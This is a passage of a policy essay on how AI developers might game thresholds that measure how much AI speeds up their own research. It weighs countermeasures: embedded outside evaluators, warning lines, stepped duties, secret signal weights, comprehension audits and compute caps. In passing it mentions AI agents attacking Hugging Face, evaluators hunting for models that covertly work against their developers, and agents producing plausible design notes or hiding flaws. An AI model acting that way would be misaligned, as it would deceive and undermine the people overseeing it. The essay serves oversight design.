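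### Telling investors one thing and regulators another

A company that is selling shares while facing a safety threshold would want its AI progress to look fast to investors and slow to whoever enforces the threshold. A dashboard ought to make this harder, since both can read it.

Suppose a company tells investors that its researchers produce eight times as much as before, and tells a regulator that its acceleration factor is below 1.5. Under the square-root rule, the first statement implies a factor of (1 + √8) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.9, while a factor below 1.5 implies that researchers are less than four times as productive. A regulator with both documents could ask the company to explain the difference. The company could reply that its researchers write more code but don't make discoveries any faster, which Kwa's constraint shows is plausible. The two statements clearly contradict each other only if there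 is an agreed way to convert one signal into another, and at present there isn't.

The signals that Anthropic published in 2026 were compatible with almost any claim the company was likely to make about its acceleration. The March staff poll implies a factor of 1.5, and even the eightfold rise in code implies only 1.9. Anthropic also wrote in June that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months instead of every seven, a speed-up of 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 across the industry. These figures are consistent with the company's August statement that its acceleration was "less than a factor of 2", but the errors are so large that the figures would also have been consistent with a factor of 1.4 or 2.2.

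Another obstacle is that the signals cover different periods. The poll is from March, the share of merged code from May, the code per engineer from the second quarter, and the compute figures from a week in July. The index describes August but is based on a sample of tasks from July. Anthropic released powerful models during this time, so if two signals disagree, the company can say that things changed between the measurements. That would be much harder to argue if every signal covered the same month.

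Vague wording also helps a company avoid contradicting itself. It can write in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" a threshold and in a risk report that it is below that threshold, and the two statements are consistent whatever the true figure is. Numbers given to both audiences could conflict, but a company that anticipates this can give them to only one.

The two motives restrain each other under some rules. If a composite trigger includes the share of code written by AI, a developer that inflates that share to impress investors also moves closer to tripping the trigger. An average weakens this restraint, since the developer can offset the rise by lowering a softer signal. If the trigger uses none of the signals that investors watch, the developer can look fast to investors and slow by the trigger's measure. Companies now choose both the signals they show investors and the signals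 their thresholds use, so they can keep the two separate.

Anthropic says it plans to publish its metrics regularly, and each new edition makes it harder to redefine a signal without leaving a visible break in the series. For example, if next year's index uses a newer Claude as the rater, the company will have to regrade the July 2026 tasks with that model before anyone can compare the two figures. If the new grades are missing, readers can reasonably ask for them.

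## Which rules make gaming harder?

Outsiders may notice when a company stops regrading an old series of figures, but they can't check the grades, because the company holds the records. A rule-maker can make hiding a figure harder or less worthwhile, or tie the safeguards to something other than speed.

### Outside evaluators with the raw data

An outside evaluator who has every model's scores can recalculate the acceleration factor with a different baseline and restore the unreleased models. With access to staff and computing records, the evaluator can also look for automated research that the company has moved to another team. Outside access therefore makes mismeasurement and relocation inside the company harder. It can't stop redefinition, though an evaluator could publish results under both the old and new wording. Evaluators would also miss work that a contractor does on its own machines,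 unless the access agreement covers contractors.

Independent measurement has a good record. China's pollution readings jumped when automatic monitors took over from local officials, and METR needed Anthropic's private numbers to show how little room "less than a factor of 2" left. But the results depend heavily on who chooses the evaluator. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. In a two-year experiment, they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat a sample of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory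 met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. That removes the worst of the Gujarat problem, but a company may still refuse to readmit an evaluator that annoys it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of the exercise, which let companies leave silently, and that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR stands by its conclusions.

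In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Six METR staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, NDTV reports. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

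OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation says a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. In many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

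The terms on publication are in between. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

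If a company left a model out of its calculation, or transferred a team to shrink an index, an evaluator would probably learn of it from an employee. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish what an employee said as evidence, unless the records show the same thing.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they don't meet the September pledge. For acceleration thresholds there is a more basic gap. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and the research lab Goodfire will analyse training runs. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four has the job of measuring how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research, so OpenAI is still the only judge of its self-improvement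 levels.

The companies' main objection is that rivals could learn how to accelerate from evidence about acceleration. Anthropic used this argument when it removed from the November report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A rule could let a company redact the methods behind a speed-up, but never the speed-up factor, its margin of error, the baseline or the number of models in the calculation. A second evaluator with the same access could check the reasoning that the public can't see. Issues in Science and Technology recommends using several evaluators with different incentives to guard against capture.

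Evaluators also need time. When three outside researchers investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, Mother Jones reports. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that this AI analysis was often wrong or missing key details. A developer could game a review like that without hiding anything, by handing over more material than the evaluators could read.

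### A warning line below the danger line

Gaming a threshold does less harm when the threshold is set well below the real danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's August statement was wrong, but the mistake exposed people to little extra danger.

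The warning line has to be further below the danger line if the factor is rising faster or a developer could hide more. Suppose the danger begins at a factor of 3, the factor rises by 0.05 a month, and safeguards take six months to build. The developer then needs a warning 0.3 below the danger line. A two-month lag in measurements adds 0.1, and if the developer could understate its reading by 0.2 without anyone noticing, the warning line has to be at 3 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 2.4 or lower. Nobody knows where the danger begins, and any error in the guess of 3 shifts the warning line by the same amount.

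A warning line leaves a margin for a small amount of mismeasurement or relocation, and it leaves time for real avoidance before the danger line, but it doesn't block any of the four responses. A developer that moves a whole project out of view will mislead everyone at both lines.

The main weakness of a warning line is that the developer can redefine it. When a developer crosses the line and the risk turns out to be low, the crossing looks like a false alarm, and the developer can reasonably argue for raising the line. If it does this each time it gets close, the warning line ends up at the danger line. The best protection is to attach only light duties to the warning, such as monthly measurement and full access for an evaluator, so that the developer gains little by moving it. These duties won't contain a dangerous model, but at this stage they are only meant to show whether one is coming.

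### Duties that rise in steps

Phasing in safeguards over several thresholds gives a developer much less reason to stay under any one of them, because crossing it adds only some of the duties. With a single threshold, crossing it triggers the full cost of the safeguards at once.

Suppose all the safeguards together impose a burden of 4 units on a developer, and understating the acceleration factor by g tenths of a point imposes a burden of g². With one line at 2.0, the developer will understate the factor by up to two tenths to stay under the line, since 2² = 4. If the safeguards are instead split into four equal packages that take effect at 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, getting under any one line avoids only 1 unit, so the developer will understate the factor by at most one tenth.

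| True factor | Safeguards with one line at 2.0 | Safeguards with four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | None due | Two packages of the three due |
| 2.05 | None, because the developer hides 0.05 | Three packages of the four due |
| 2.15 | None, because the developer hides 0.15 | All four |
| 2.30 | All | All four |

With steps, a developer that games the rule escapes only a quarter of the safeguards. If true factors are spread evenly, the total amount of understatement is the same under both rules, because four lines with half the reach lead twice as many developers to understate by half as much. But with steps, nobody hides a large gap, and nobody at 2.15 goes without any safeguards.

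Steps weaken the motive for mismeasurement, relocation and redefinition. They also weaken the motive for real avoidance at the top line, because slowing down there no longer saves a developer the full 4 units. However, the developer now has some reason to slow down from 1.4 onwards.

Evidence from tax systems supports the principle. Pakistan applied a higher tax rate to a person's whole income once it passed a cut-off, so people just above the cut-off kept less than people just below it. Applying the higher rate only to income above the cut-off would have avoided this. The global bank score is less encouraging, since its surcharge already rises in steps and banks still shrink in December. But each step is large, at half a percentage point. In 2023 the US Federal Reserve proposed steps of a tenth of a point for American banks, which would cut the gain from dropping just below a line by four-fifths.

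A more serious objection is that some safeguards don't work when only partly in place. Security that blocks half of a state-backed thief's methods may not prevent any thefts, because the thief can use the other half. A developer can still introduce these safeguards in a sensible order, first logging what its AI agents do, then admitting evaluators, then reaching RAND's Level 3 and later Level 4 security. The last set of safeguards will still be large, so evaluators should examine it most closely.

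### A number with discretion behind it

The EU's compute rule combines a number with a judgement, because the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters in the model
- the quality or size of its training data
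- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output it handles
- its results in tests, including how autonomous it is, how easily it learns new tasks and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end-users

This works against relocation. A developer can stay under the threshold by training a model with 10²⁴ operations and making up the difference with heavy use of run-time compute, but the Commission can still designate the model because of its test results. Bunching also becomes pointless if the regulator is likely to look closely at models just under the threshold. And since the Commission can amend both the criteria and the threshold, companies subject to the rule don't control its wording, although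 they can lobby those who do.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act would need rewriting to cover AI research automation. Its criteria describe a model, not the speed of the research that produces the next one. Two of them count customers, so a model that only the company's own researchers use would score low on both. A version for acceleration could presume that a developer has crossed the threshold at an acceleration factor of 2, and let a regulator designate a developer at 1.7 if compute's share of its research spending and METR's time horizon were both rising sharply.

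Discretion can be slow, as the US government's handling of Nvidia's H20 showed. It can also favour the developer, which may ask the European Commission to exempt a model above the threshold. A deadline for decisions would help reduce delay. So would keeping the duties in force during a dispute, because the developer would then gain nothing by prolonging it. The AI Act has one such safeguard, which requires a developer to wait at least six months after a designation before asking the Commission to reassess it.

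Who holds the discretion matters too. Anthropic's threshold also combines a number with judgement, and in November the company used that judgement to declare the threshold crossed. A different company with the same wording could have decided otherwise, and no outside body could have overruled it.

The number goes out of date as tests become too easy and developers replace them, and each replacement is a chance to redefine it. An article in Issues in Science and Technology suggests giving every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless somebody shows that it still measures what it should. The article also cites a US Food and Drug Administration rule that requires companies to say in advance what changes they will make to medical devices that use AI and how they will validate those changes. An AI developer could likewise commit to running the old and new capability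 indexes side by side for two model generations, which would show whether changing the index had lowered its reading.

### Soft signals and hidden weights

The three-signal example showed that a composite trigger becomes much harder to game when the easily moved signals have little weight. Frankel and Kartik make a related argument that a rule-maker should commit to reacting less to data people can manipulate than the data seem to warrant.

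Suppose, as an invented example, that safeguards should match a developer's true acceleration factor, and that each developer understates its factor in proportion to both the strength of the rule's reaction and its own skill at gaming. The rule-maker can't see this skill, which varies between developers as much as their true factors do. If safeguards rise one for one with the reading, the average squared mismatch is as large as it would be if the rule-maker ignored the readings. The mismatch is smallest when safeguards rise by about 0.59 for each point of the reading, which makes it 71 per cent smaller.

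The rule-maker will find it hard to stick to a reaction of 0.59. Developers who expect a weak reaction understate little, so the rule-maker gets fairly accurate readings, and the best reaction to those readings is 0.74. If developers foresee this, they understate more from the start. The two sides then settle at about 0.68, and the mismatch is a tenth larger than under a firm commitment. Writing the reaction into law is one way to make the commitment hold.

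The rule-maker can also keep secret how much each signal counts. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker with two tasks who privately knows which is easier. If he doesn't know how much each task will count, he divides his effort more evenly than under any simple published scheme. But the employer has to compensate him for the uncertainty in his pay.

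In the earlier example, signals A, B and C are each 1 unit over their limits and cost 5, 2 and 0.25 to bring down. A rule-maker could draw one of them at random after the reporting period and apply a single threshold to it. Lowering a signal would then protect the developer only one time in three. If the safeguards cost 4, a one-third chance of avoiding them is worth about 1.33, so the developer lowers only C and the rule catches it two times in three. If they cost 20, the developer lowers all three signals for 7.25, as it would under the any-one rule. The random draw gives false alarms in only 5 per cent of periods, compared with 14 per cent under the any-one rule, but it is weaker when the safeguards are cheap. With safeguards at 4, the any-one rule would have caught the developer every time.

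Both methods help mainly against mismeasurement and against shifting work from an area one signal covers to an area another covers. Neither prevents real avoidance, which lowers every signal at once, and the choice of signal makes no difference to a developer that can hide a whole project.

Developers can fairly object that they need to know a rule to obey it. A company can't plan months of security work around a secret formula, and the public can't hold anyone to it. To limit this problem, the rule-maker can publish the signals, limits and safeguards, and conceal only which signal the auditors will examine in depth this quarter, which is roughly how tax inspections work. Secrecy is also impossible while companies write their own thresholds, since a company like Anthropic knows how much weight it gives each signal. Ederer and colleagues find that opacity is less likely to be worthwhile when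 the worker strongly prefers one task. That describes AI developers quite well, since they can influence a staff survey much more easily than an outside test.

### Audits of what people understand

A rule could also test directly whether people can still check the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. Every important question about the design, the software or the process must get an adequate answer from at least one of them, though they don't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network better than the rest of the field can.

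If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team corrects the shortfall. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases.

Under this gate a developer can go as fast as its staff can follow, so it has no acceleration factor to understate and no reason to slow down to stay under a threshold. Auditors can pick any research activity, so moving work to another team in the company doesn't exempt it from audit. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the gate also covers a gap in Anthropic's index, which is that a person can supervise, correct and approve work that Claude "leads" and still not understand it.

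Auditing a random sample of projects takes less work than auditing all of them. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the chance drops to 58 per cent, and raising it to 99 per cent takes 90 audits. Auditors would then have to rely on clues, such as large changes to the code that drew few human comments.

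A company could try to game the audits in several ways, and the proposal anticipates most of them:

- *Cramming.* Teams could study work they never understood. Auditors tell them late, schedule the meeting soon afterwards, depart from the agenda to probe rehearsed answers, and look for written evidence from when the team did the work.
- *Sending the best talkers.* Auditors compare the people who attend with the project's records, and can disregard anyone who had no role in it.
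- *Stalling.* If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold as if the team had failed.
- *Splitting projects into trivial pieces.* Auditors define a contribution by its purpose and effect rather than its size.

If cramming still gets half of the failing teams through, the visible failure rate falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent, but 17 audits still have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one failing team. Faked documents worry me somewhat less here than they would in a financial audit, but they are still a concern because an AI agent can write plausible design notes as it works, and these would look like evidence that somebody understood the design at the time.

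The evidence so far supports the worry more than the remedy. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, code volume has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. They also cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well. But they know of no published safety regime for frontier AI that makes proof of understanding a condition for continuing.

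An interview can reward confident speakers, and someone can understand a design well and still miss a flaw an AI hid in it. The proposal partly addresses the first problem with appeals, allowances for nerves and language, and a rule that a failure can't count against anyone's career. It isn't meant to find hidden flaws, so a company would need separate controls on its AI agents for those. Redefinition is harder to rule out, because the standards would be in each company's own safety framework, and the company could lower them a little each year unless a regulator or accrediting body ran the review board.

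### Compute caps and waiting periods

Lifland and others (2026), as summarised by Bodkin and colleagues, would cap the compute that developers spend on capabilities research and make them wait before using a new model for AI research. Both measures restrict acceleration directly instead of relying on a threshold to make developers avoid it, so neither depends on an estimate of the acceleration factor.

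How much a cap achieves depends on whether clever researchers can make up for missing chips. Cotra's square-root rule applies to both labour and compute for experiments. Under this rule, if AI multiplies labour by 9, halving the compute cuts the speed of discovery from 3 times the original to √(9 × 0.5) ≈ 2.1 times, and returning to the original speed would take a cut to one ninth. But if every new idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, halving the compute halves the speed no matter how good the AI is. Nobody has settled which assumption is closer to the truth, and the right cap is very different under each.

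A developer could game a cap on capabilities research by calling the work "safety" or "product" work, or by paying a partner to run the experiments. A cap on all compute except what serves customers would leave fewer labels to dispute, and chip counts, electricity bills and invoices are harder to fake than a description of a project's purpose. The cap would also have to include compute used by AI agents doing research, or a developer could shift its spending to them.

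A waiting period would lead to arguments about when the clock starts. Suppose a new model can't be used for research until six months after its training ends. A developer that trains continuously could describe this month's model as an update to one that finished training six months ago. It could also have the new model teach an older one that is already allowed to do research, or release the new model as a coding product that its own researchers also use. A strict rule would restart the clock after any substantial further training and count teaching another model as use. The rule would then have to define "substantial", and developers could keep further training just below that threshold.

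Even a waiting period that developers partly evade would slow the loop somewhat. If AI's contribution to research labour doubles every six months, researchers who have to wait six months work with half the AI labour they could have had, and in Cotra's model they make discoveries about 29 per cent more slowly. Testers also get six months to examine the new model before it can influence its successor. Developers will object that rivals abroad won't wait. A rule that binds every developer in one country would only partly answer that objection. A full answer would require an agreement between governments, with a way to check each other's data centres.
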